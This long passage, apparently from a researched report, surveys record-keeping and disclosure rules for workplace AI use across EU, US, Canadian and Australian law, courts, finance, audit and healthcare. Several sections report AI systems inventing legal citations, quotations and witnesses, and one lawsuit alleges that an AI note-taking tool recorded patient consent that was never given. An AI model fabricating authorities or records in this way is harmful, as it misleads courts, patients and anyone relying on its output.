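The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires logging only for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include analysing and filtering job applications. They also include assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope,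 a trade association for leasing companies.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the maker, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the system has become risky or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The Act sets out these purposes but doesn't prescribe a format or specific fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out.

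A recruiting assistant might therefore comply by logging times, versions and errors, without keeping any of the summaries it writes. A regulator could reply that nobody can monitor a summarising tool without seeing some of its summaries. Article 12 doesn't settle the point for hiring, but it is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

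Providers and the organisations using the system, which the Act calls deployers, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. The full text on the European Commission's page *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep the logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

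If the warehouse company's recruiting software runs on its maker's servers, the maker may control all the logs. The two articles together would still cover those logs. They might not cover a copy held by the supplier of the underlying language model, because that supplier may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruiting system.

### When the EU duties begin

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives these dates:

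- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law

Many guides still give the old date, including *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That guide is otherwise useful on the evidence employers need.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant new date, the Act's requirements apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model of system, so if the maker lawfully sells one copy of the recruiting assistant before 2 December 2027, a company that buys the same unchanged version in 2029 is also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

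How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Makers often update AI products, and replacing the language model behind a recruiting assistant could alter every summary it writes. An employer that relies on the exemption would need a record of those updates to defend its position.

### What the EU articles leave out

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require those people to record why they accepted or rejected the system's output. The recruiter's company could comply fully with the logging articles and still have no record of why it turned the man down.

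The IAPP warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of who the reviewer was, what she had authority to decide, what should have prompted her to intervene, and whom she could turn to. This evidence would help establish whether the recruiter was in a position to disagree with the assistant, but it would not include her reason for rejecting a particular applicant.

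Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company could write that explanation after the request arrives, so it may be a rationalisation.

Everyday chatbot use mostly falls outside the logging articles. Drafting an email or tidying a report is not in Annex III, and the high-risk category depends largely on what the provider intended the system for. If the recruiter pasted the applications into a general chatbot on her phone, the provider may never have intended it for hiring, and her employer would not control any logs. But a company that deliberately adapts a general assistant to screen applicants may take on a provider's duties, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

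Even a specialised recruiting tool might be exempt under the Act, since its maker could argue that summarising CVs is only a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work. A maker that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for that documentation.

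Article 26 gives the rejected applicant no right to see the logs. A national equality body can obtain records kept under the Act through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary. The equality body could then be a forum in Bovens's sense, or at least help one, but only if the records still exist.

### Employment records in the United States

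California's rules are based on the employment decision rather than the software's risk category. The state's Civil Rights Council added provisions on automated decisions to its employment discrimination regulations, effective 1 October 2025. The regulations define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job. One example they give is screening CVs for particular terms or patterns.

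Employers must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the date of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for that employer. The same four-year period covers job applications and selection criteria. Previously, employment records had to be kept for two years. Once an employer learns of a formal complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over, even if that takes more than four years.

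The retention period makes sense given California's deadline for discrimination complaints, which is generally three years. If an applicant complains near the deadline, the employer should still have the records.

Under this definition, the employer very likely has to keep the summary of the man's CV, because the recruiter used it to decide. The employer probably has to keep her prompt too, since it went into the system. A general chatbot could qualify, because the definition does not depend on whether its maker intended it for hiring. The definition excludes ordinary word processors and spreadsheets unless they make an employment decision.

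The rule requires employers to keep existing data, but it doesn't require anyone to create a record of a decision. For example, the employer must keep a note in which the recruiter wrote that she wanted five years of supervisory experience, but there may be nothing to keep if she never wrote this down. The regulation may also apply to the private chatbot's summary on her phone, though an employer that doesn't know about the summary can't preserve it.

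US federal rules are older and less specific. Private employers with at least 15 employees must generally keep application forms and other hiring records for one year after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the final outcome. The rules do not mention AI summaries, but a summary that a recruiter used to reject someone looks like a hiring record.

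### Prompts at brokerage firms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required American brokerage firms to preserve the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal memoranda. Firms must keep these records for at least three years, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two. Since amendments in 2022, firms may store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible.

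It is unresolved whether this covers an employee's conversation with a chatbot. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses his private ChatGPT account to write a procedure for supervising employees' share trading. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks key elements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms under the SEC, then asks who wrote it, but the officer has kept neither his prompts nor the answers.

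There are good arguments that he did not have to. People usually communicate with other people, and instructing a chatbot resembles typing a query into a database or a formula into a spreadsheet, which firms generally don't treat as communications. A procedure for compliance staff might also fall outside the firm's "business as such" if that phrase means trading securities.

Diamond and Sheridan also give arguments for keeping the exchange. It looks like a written conversation, and it passes through the systems of an outside company whose staff may review some of it. It can also show how carefully the officer worked, much as an internal memo would. If the exchange isn't kept, an employee could hide shortcuts from a later investigation.

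The last of these arguments explains why a regulator would want the record, but a prompt isn't a communication just because a record of it would be useful. The "business as such" defence may be weaker than it sounds. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected Arete Wealth Management's argument that it did not have to keep text messages about outside sales and compliance matters. Those messages were between people, however, so the ruling does not settle whether a prompt to a chatbot is a communication.

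If an employee pastes an AI answer into an email to a client, the ordinary record-keeping rules apply to that email. FINRA holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell investors, and firms must retain those exchanges as communications with the public. It is less clear whether firms must keep the prompts and drafts behind a piece of work.

*AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, reported in July that neither regulator had decided whether a prompt is a record. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) also reported a lack of AI-specific retention rules, citing a panel that a compliance-technology company had assembled. The panellists stressed that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

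FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists measures that firms "may want to consider", including storing prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and tracking which model version was in use and when. These suggestions do not create a new retention rule, but a firm that followed both could answer much of the second of the five questions, what went in and what came out.

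FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further on AI agents. FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to the firm's systems and clear authority to shut an agent down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. It warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents working with little human checking. A quarter of its member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

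In 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms more than $1.1 billion in total because employees had discussed business on private phones and messaging apps without keeping the messages. A private chatbot creates a similar gap in the records. Diamond and Sheridan think large fines over AI prompts are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but later leadership could be stricter. They advise cautious firms to allow only approved AI services that preserve prompts and answers.

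### Audit working papers

Auditors of company accounts must record more of their own judgement than the AI Act requires of deployers. The UK's auditing standard on documentation requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also record the significant professional judgements behind those conclusions, who did the work and who reviewed it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a similar standard for audits of companies listed in the United States.

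Suppose an auditor asks an AI assistant to summarise 200 leases, and one summary omits a penalty clause. Her file should identify the leases she tested, how she tested them and what she concluded. If she relied on the summaries, a later reviewer would need to know that to understand her work. Neither standard has a general rule that every prompt must be kept, so she might keep the final summary and leave out the three earlier attempts.

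US law may cover some of that other material. A separate SEC rule requires auditors to keep documents created in connection with an audit if they contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to it, including documents that contradict the final conclusion. Under this wording, an assistant's answer that mentioned the penalty clause could be a record even if the auditor ignored the answer.

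British audit firms must generally keep working papers for at least six years from the end of the accounting period, and American rules require seven years. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments cut the deadline for completing the file from 45 days after the release of the audit report to 14. After that, an auditor may add documents but not remove them, and must record who added each one, when and why. This makes it harder to improve the recorded reasons for a decision after someone has found a mistake.

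Audit firms have kept good files on individual audits without learning from them whether AI improves their work. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audit, together with a review of how six large firms approve automated tools, including AI. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They counted how often teams used a tool, largely for purposes such as managing licences.

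Like the token totals on Meta's leaderboard, those counts measure activity. To learn whether the tool helped, a firm would have to compare similar audits with and without it, or test it on accounts containing known errors. The FRC's finding shows only that the firms lacked the measurements to know whether the tools made audits worse.

### The recruiter's file after eight months

The recruiter used the assistant on 3 March, and the complaint arrived in early November. The table lists the records that each set of rules would require an organisation to have at that point. The organisation may have chosen to keep more.

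| Rules | Would they cover her morning? | Minimum period | What must still exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, now | No, the logging duties have not begun | None | Nothing under this Act |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the assistant is high-risk and not exempt as an older system | Six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it | Perhaps nothing |
| California employment rules | Very likely | Four years | The CV, the summary, probably the prompt, and any written criteria |
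| US federal employment rules | Yes, for the hiring records | One year | The CV, and the summary if it counts as a hiring record |
| SEC rule for brokerage firms | Only at such a firm, and doubtful for hiring | Three years | The prompt and summary, if they count as business communications |
| UK audit rules | No, but they would cover an auditor's comparable work | Six years | The work done, the evidence and the main judgements |
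| US audit rules | No, but they would cover an auditor's comparable work | Seven years | Much the same, plus some analyses outside the main file |

The EU's six-month minimum would expire on 3 September, two months before the complaint. The man's lawyer could argue that six months is too short to be "appropriate" for a hiring tool, since applicants can take longer to discover a problem and complain. The company would answer that it kept the logs for the Act's six-month minimum. Article 26 contains no formula for settling the dispute and no rule that extends the period when someone complains.

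Default retention periods can be shorter than even that minimum. Microsoft keeps its audit log for 180 days by default, which is one to four days less than six calendar months, depending on the starting date. If that were the only log of a high-risk system, the employer would have to keep it longer. ChatGPT Enterprise's 30-day retention period would be too short under every rule in the table that sets a period, unless the employer downloaded the log.

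In California, a reviewer should be able to compare the summary with the CV and see that the assistant left out six years of night shifts. That would answer the second question and might explain the rejection.

### Cost and privacy

Storage is the smallest part of the cost because text takes up little space. Most of the expense comes from connecting the assistant's log to the applicant database, controlling who can read the log, and searching it when someone complains. Small firms may have nobody to do this work.

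The EU has responded to the cost objection mainly by delaying the rules. In the preamble to the July regulation, it accepts that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that keeping the August 2026 date risked increasing costs significantly. The EU has also extended simpler documentation rules to some medium-sized companies (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Both changes help the companies that make and use AI systems, but the delay also means at least 16 more months in which applicants can be rejected without a logging duty under the Act.

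Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the original proposal, describes a warning from the EU's data protection authorities that postponement would leave long periods without effective safeguards, especially when combined with exemptions for older systems. The authorities also objected to start dates that depended on a later decision by the European Commission. Lawmakers responded by fixing the dates in the regulation, but they kept the delay and the exemption for older systems. The proposal would also have removed the duty to register systems whose makers consider them exempt from the high-risk category, but lawmakers kept a simplified version of it.

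Financial and audit regulators have mostly tried to limit costs by leaving the details to firms. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, and the FRC presents its AI guidance as non-prescriptive. This lets firms avoid storing useless material, but they may not learn that they kept too little until an investigator asks for records they don't have. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has criticised the earlier fines over private messages as overreach.

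Privacy is a stronger objection to long retention than the cost of storage. The recruiter filled a dozen other jobs in eight months, a rate of 18 a year. If each attracted 200 applications, her employer would hold applications and summaries for about 1,800 people under a six-month rule and 14,400 under California's four-year rule. Almost none of those people will ever complain, but a data breach could expose all of their records.

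The AI Act deals with the conflict between record-keeping and privacy by letting data protection law override its six-month minimum. California requires longer retention so that applicants have evidence when they bring a claim. An employer can reduce the privacy risk under either law by restricting access and keeping older files separate from those its recruiters use every day, but it can't delete a Californian applicant's data after six months just to protect privacy.

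Preserving records only when a dispute begins would expose fewer people. The July regulation gives the EU's AI Office a similar power to order companies to retain the data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. This power applies to systems the office supervises directly, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. But an order that reached the warehouse company in November could not recover a summary the company had deleted in September.

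## Duties to tell others that AI was used

California's rule very likely requires the warehouse company to keep the summary of the man's CV, but it doesn't require the company to tell him the summary exists. An applicant who has never heard of the assistant has no reason to ask for its output. Other laws cover disclosure. For example, from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require employers to inform applicants when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

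American courts have some of the most detailed disclosure rules, because lawyers there have filed briefs citing cases that chatbots invented. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on AI in court filings in 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*. A standing order sets a judge's requirements for all of their cases. The order's certificate, on the website of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023), let lawyers promise either that they would not draft with generative AI or that a human being would check whatever it drafted "using print reporters or traditional legal databases".

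Hundreds of judges have since issued their own rules or guidance. By December 2025, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray listed 190 that required disclosure, verification or both, 479 that suggested caution, and five that banned AI.

### Five kinds of court rule

The least demanding rules require only a statement that the lawyer used AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) require a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under a separate heading. The lawyer doesn't have to say which parts the AI wrote unless the judge asks. A federal judge held that the rule covers briefs but not the complaint that opens a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

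A lawyer can be sanctioned under this rule without fabricating anything. In October 2025 Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer, "but not for fake case citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025). In his opinion, *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Kinkeade faulted the lawyer for leaving the disclosure of AI use out of a brief. He also found a breach of Rule 11, the federal rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal and factual basis.

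To comply with even a simple disclosure rule, lawyers have to know what counts as AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. Legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer who must disclose "any use of AI" may have used it without knowing. A standing order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) covers AI "in any capacity" and requires a certificate under penalty of perjury.

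In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a judge in Miami-Dade County, suggests that lawyers there disclose the use of tools that create new content, but not tools that only check or reformat what they wrote. Under this rule of thumb, a lawyer would need to disclose a paragraph that Copilot drafted in Word, but not the use of Word's spellchecker.

Several New York state judges also want to know which parts the AI wrote. Justice Nancy Bannon, for example, requires lawyers to name the program and specify the portions it drafted. Identifying those portions is easy when a lawyer pastes in a chatbot's paragraph unchanged, but much harder when the lawyer has rewritten it three times.

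Other judges require certification that a person checked the work. Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan requires parties to disclose any generative AI they used to prepare a filing. If AI drafted any of the text, they must also certify that they reviewed and verified those portions and complied with Rule 11. They don't have to certify this if they used AI only for research.

The research exemption seems to conflict with the purpose of the certificates. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for a helpful precedent, gets an invented one and writes the sentence about it herself, she has used AI for research. She would have to disclose the chatbot but not certify that she checked the case, although Rule 11 would still apply. Judge John Cronan, in the same court, requires a stricter certificate that describes in detail the steps the lawyer took to verify authorities and facts.

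In July 2023, well before most judges had any requirements for lawyers' use of AI, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the Northern District of California set out his in *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (Kang, 2023). Yeary, who surveyed such orders for a blog on drug and device litigation, reports that lawyers must identify AI-drafted text, keep records of it in case the court asks, and keep every prompt they submit.

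The purpose of keeping the prompts is to protect confidential information. The order quoted by eDiscovery Today (2026) warns that the owner of a public AI tool may retain whatever users type into it. The court could use the prompts to find out whether a lawyer had pasted an opponent's trade secrets into a chatbot. Lawyers can't rely on their software to keep the prompts, because a lawsuit can easily last longer than the software's default retention period. Whether an opponent may read the prompts is a separate question, which depends on legal privilege.

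A few courts ban AI, usually with exceptions. The Western District of North Carolina requires filers to certify that nobody used AI to research the filing, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation. Judge Newman of the Southern District of Ohio bans AI from filings, but the ban does not cover information from legal search engines, internet search engines or Microsoft's office software.

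These exceptions have grown as the products have changed. Microsoft's office software now includes Copilot. Benjamin lists the AI versions of Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases, among the tools that lawyers in Miami had to disclose. A lawyer in North Carolina could plausibly use the same tools and still certify that she had complied with the ban.

| What the rule demands | Example | What the court learns | What it still can't tell |
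|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of use | Northern District of Texas | The lawyer used AI | What the AI did and whether anyone checked it |
| Identification of AI-written parts | Justice Bannon | Which passages to examine | How much the AI shaped the rest |
| Certification of a check | Judge Broderick | Who vouches for the text | Whether the check took place |
| Retention of prompts | Judge Kang | What the lawyer typed, if the court asks | What the lawyer typed into a tool she didn't record |
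| A ban | Western District of North Carolina | The lawyer denies using AI, with exceptions | Whether the denial is true |

### Florida, the Tenth Circuit and a failed challenge

From 15 January 2026, court filers in Miami-Dade, Florida, who used generative AI had to disclose it, certify that they had independently verified all facts and citations, and accept full responsibility. Several other Florida circuits had similar orders. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida called these orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of obligations, and it barred the state's courts from imposing them after 15 June (*In re*, 2026).

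In their place, anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves, and judges can impose sanctions up to dismissal of the case. It applies whether or not AI was used, so it also covers a lawyer who copies a wrong citation from an old brief, and nobody has to decide whether a particular Word feature counts as generative. However, judges and opponents no longer learn from the filing that AI was involved, which might have prompted them to check it more closely.

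The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers six western and central states, kept a rule specific to AI. It adopted the rule on 20 November 2026, effective 1 January 2027. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and self-represented parties will have to certify that a person verified all the authorities and quotations in a filing prepared with AI.

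The person checking the document must also confirm that the cited decisions support the argument, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. That goes beyond Florida's wording, since a lawyer can accurately cite a real case that doesn't support her argument. The court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose fines. It can sanction the lawyer, the client or both, so a client could lose an appeal because the lawyer skipped a check.

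No other federal appeals court has adopted such a rule. The Fifth Circuit proposed one in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal "largely redundant" and warned of satellite litigation, in which the parties fight over the certificate instead of the case. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had this duty but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that breached it.

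Both sides therefore accept that the certificate adds no new duty to check. They disagree about whether signing it makes people carry out the duty they already have. The Tenth Circuit could compare the number of invented citations it receives before and after January 2027, though the number might fall even without the rule.

Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If AI drafted any language, "even if later edited by a human", they must certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations are real. A Colorado plaintiff raised a constitutional objection in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a case before Wang.

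The plaintiff argued that this compelled him to speak, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his preparatory work and amounted to a judge making law. Wang rejected all his arguments as "without merit" in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives reasons that her short ruling does not: courts have long required statements in filings, such as word counts and who funded certain briefs, and free speech is very limited in court proceedings.

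The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Wang was defending her own order. But the free-speech argument looks weak against any rule that only requires people to disclose which tool they used. The objection about preparatory work would be stronger if a judge demanded the prompts, because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy.

### Canada and New South Wales

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that is prepared for a case and contains AI-generated content. The court compares the AI's role to that of a co-author. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to criticise her draft and then makes the changes herself doesn't need a declaration. Judge Broderick's disclosure rule is broader, covering any generative AI used in preparing a document, whether or not the AI wrote any of it.

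Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has generally barred people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, which should contain a person's own knowledge. Affidavits must state that AI was not used in this way. Lawyers may use AI for written arguments, but the author must then confirm in the document that the legal authorities cited exist, are accurate and are relevant. The author can't rely only on an AI tool to check them.

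This distinction matters because AI can invent facts as well as cases. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* describes a defence lawyer's brief in a New Mexico murder appeal that contained invented witnesses and police testimony. Florida's new clause covers only legal authorities, so for invented facts a judge there would have to rely on the older requirement that a filing have "good grounds". In June 2026, Connecticut's judges introduced a duty to verify AI output that also covers evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

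### How invented citations come to light

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher and data consultant, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI invented. It had about 500 entries by early November 2025. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer such cases worldwide in 2026 than in 2025, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models.

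The database counts only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. It misses invented citations that nobody looked up, and a court's decision can come months after the faulty filing. A drop in invented citations doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors of other kinds. If a model cites a real case but misstates the ruling, a quick search will show that the case exists, but only someone who reads it will find the mistake.

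People discover invented citations by looking them up, which doesn't require a usage log. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions that the other side had cited. A log of the chatbot session wouldn't have helped them, because an invented case in a log looks just like a real one.

Logs become more useful when a court must decide whom to blame and how severely. One of the lawyers in *Mata* claimed to have done research beyond a chatbot, but the chatbot was the only source of his substantive arguments. The judge found bad faith, partly because of shifting explanations like this one, and imposed a $5,000 fine. With a complete record of the lawyer's prompts and searches, the court could have checked his account much sooner.

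Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports a California case, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, in which the AI use was undisputed and the question was who had checked the result. A lawyer used AI to add quotations to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial. His office's protocol was for a person to verify all AI output. He said he had asked his paralegal to check the additions, but she believed he had already checked them. The opposing side noticed that some of the quotations were fictitious.

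The appeals court found the protocol inadequate even as written, because the state bar's guidance requires a lawyer, not a paralegal, to review AI output. It also found the account of the misunderstanding vague. After realising that nobody had verified the quotations, the lawyer took more than three months to withdraw them. The court fined him $1,500. A usage log could have shown when he generated the quotations but not what he told the paralegal, so the reviewer would have needed their messages or a record of who checked each citation.

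### Patient messages and recorded visits

A lawyer can look up a suspicious case in minutes, but a patient usually has no comparable way to check a message about a blood test. The purpose of telling patients about AI is therefore to let them decide how far to trust the message and whether to ask a person.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. Each communication must include instructions for contacting a human and a notice that generative AI produced it. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat, and patients must hear it at the start and end of a phone call. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

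The notice isn't required if a licensed or certified health care provider reads and reviews the message before it goes out. Suppose an AI system drafts the same explanation of a cholesterol result for two patients. If the system sends one automatically, that patient must get the notice, but if a nurse reads the other before sending it, that patient need not be told that AI was involved.

There is a good argument for this exemption. Patients mainly need a competent person to check the message, and the exemption gives clinics that want to avoid the notice a reason to provide that check. But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be or require a record of it.

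Review can be superficial even when a doctor does it. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Automation bias is a likely explanation. All of those messages would have qualified for California's exemption, because a licensed doctor had reviewed them. If a clinic recorded when each draft was opened, edited and sent, it could at least find the replies that were sent within seconds of being opened.

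Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to both review the records it creates and tell the patient that they used AI. A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. In Illinois, therapists who use AI to record or transcribe a session have needed the client's written consent since August 2025.

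Recording has become common because many doctors now use AI note-taking tools. These tools record the conversation, transcribe it and draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs before it goes into the medical record. The product and the clinic's contract determine what happens to the audio, transcript and draft. Some tools never store the audio, and others delete it after a set period.

Suppose a patient complains after eight months that she mentioned chest pain and her doctor ignored it. The clinic kept only the signed note, which doesn't mention chest pain, so a reviewer can't tell whether the patient is mistaken, the AI tool left out the remark, or the doctor removed it. Keeping the audio would settle the matter, but the clinic would have to store thousands of private conversations. Keeping the tool's draft with the signed note would be less intrusive and would at least show what the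 doctor changed.

In a lawsuit filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient of Sharp HealthCare alleges that the notes from his visit stated that he knew about the recording and had agreed to it, when nobody had asked him. If he is right, the AI tool helped to create a false record of his consent. The recording would be the surest evidence of whether he was asked.

### Freelancers without a rule

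Most work is not covered by a court rule or patient law on disclosing AI use. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what people do in that situation in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. They interviewed 41 freelancers from online platforms, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. The platforms had no tools for detecting AI, and most clients gave no written guidance. Nearly four in five freelancers used AI in their work.

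Of the 41 people interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked. Nine disclosed it with reassurances, for example that they had used it only for proofreading, and eight decided case by case. Five told clients at the outset, and three never disclosed it.

About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. One reason is that many freelancers thought it was obvious. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could spot AI use most of the time just by looking at the work, but clients rated their own confidence in doing so at 3.1 out of 5. A freelancer can therefore wrongly assume that a client has noticed the AI use.

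Many freelancers thought that announcing AI use would be as odd as announcing which program they used for email. Some also inferred permission from the terms of a job. One said that if a client wants 500 spreadsheet tasks by next Wednesday, "that's a clear green light for AI." Fear of disapproval was not the main reason freelancers stayed silent, although Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure can lower trust.

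Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written policies to 100 more freelancers, who often misread them. When a policy allowed AI for "minor" tasks, freelancers tended to think it allowed more than the client intended. They considered drafting an email minor, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer.

Hwang and colleagues found that clients who banned AI expected freelancers who broke the ban to disclose it, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would only confirm the misconduct. They were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. A ban may therefore keep clients from learning about the uses that concern them most. However, these findings come from answers about hypothetical behaviour, not from observing what freelancers did on real jobs.

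Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" to replace the yes-or-no question of whether AI was used. Proofreading might need no disclosure, supportive use a brief note, and a substantial contribution a summary of the process. Fully automated work could need advance approval or an audit. People would not have to report trivial uses, but clients and freelancers would still have to agree on what counts as substantial, which they disagreed about in the survey. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend giving concrete examples. They have not tested the ladder.

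### Disclosure and the person's part in the work

Readers may learn very little from a yes-or-no disclosure, even if it is true. Two lawyers could both write "AI was used in this brief" even if one read every case the tool suggested and the other read none.

*The Fabricated Front* gives evidence that what people conceal is often how much effort or attention they gave, which a statement that AI was used doesn't reveal. The paper analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic conducted with an AI interviewer. A language model classified each account by what AI obscured and whether the worker resisted or allowed it. Where AI could obscure whose voice or reasoning a piece of work contained, the model counted 344 cases in which workers resisted and 464 in which they allowed it. For effort, attention and uncertainty, it counted 50 cases in which they resisted and 822 in which they allowed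 it. Two people coded 50 of the interviews by hand, and they agreed with the model on 83% and 86% of their judgements about whether and how clearly each kind of concealment appeared.

One software developer used AI to finish a task in 16 minutes and let his employer believe it had taken all day. He and the other developers shared their AI tools with each other but hid them from management. A medical student used an AI tool to check her diagnosis before presenting it to a senior doctor, partly because she was too nervous to ask colleagues. If the developer and the student had disclosed only that they used AI, the employer still wouldn't have known how much time was saved, and the senior doctor still wouldn't have known what the student was unsure of.

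The paper concludes that general disclosure policies do little about this, and that employers should instead decide which acts a person may not delegate, which kinds of involvement must remain open to inspection, and who may inspect them. The interviews are good evidence that people conceal different things from different audiences, though all the accounts are self-reported and the participants came from online work platforms. The research didn't test more specific rules, so it doesn't show whether they would work better.

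Defenders of certification can reply that a court doesn't need to know how a lawyer worked if it knows who answers for the result. Judge Starr's certificate makes the signer responsible "regardless of whether generative artificial intelligence drafted any portion". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, in California, treats the signature itself as confirmation that the lawyer personally checked what the AI produced. In *Del Biaggio*, the court knew whom to fine despite the confusion between lawyer and paralegal.

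This reply is convincing on responsibility, but a certificate doesn't show that the signer did the checking, since a false one reads the same as a true one. Courts can tolerate this because an opponent has the motive and the means to check the citations. But if the recruiter signs a statement that she checked every summary against the CV, the rejected applicant can't test it, because he has never seen the summary.

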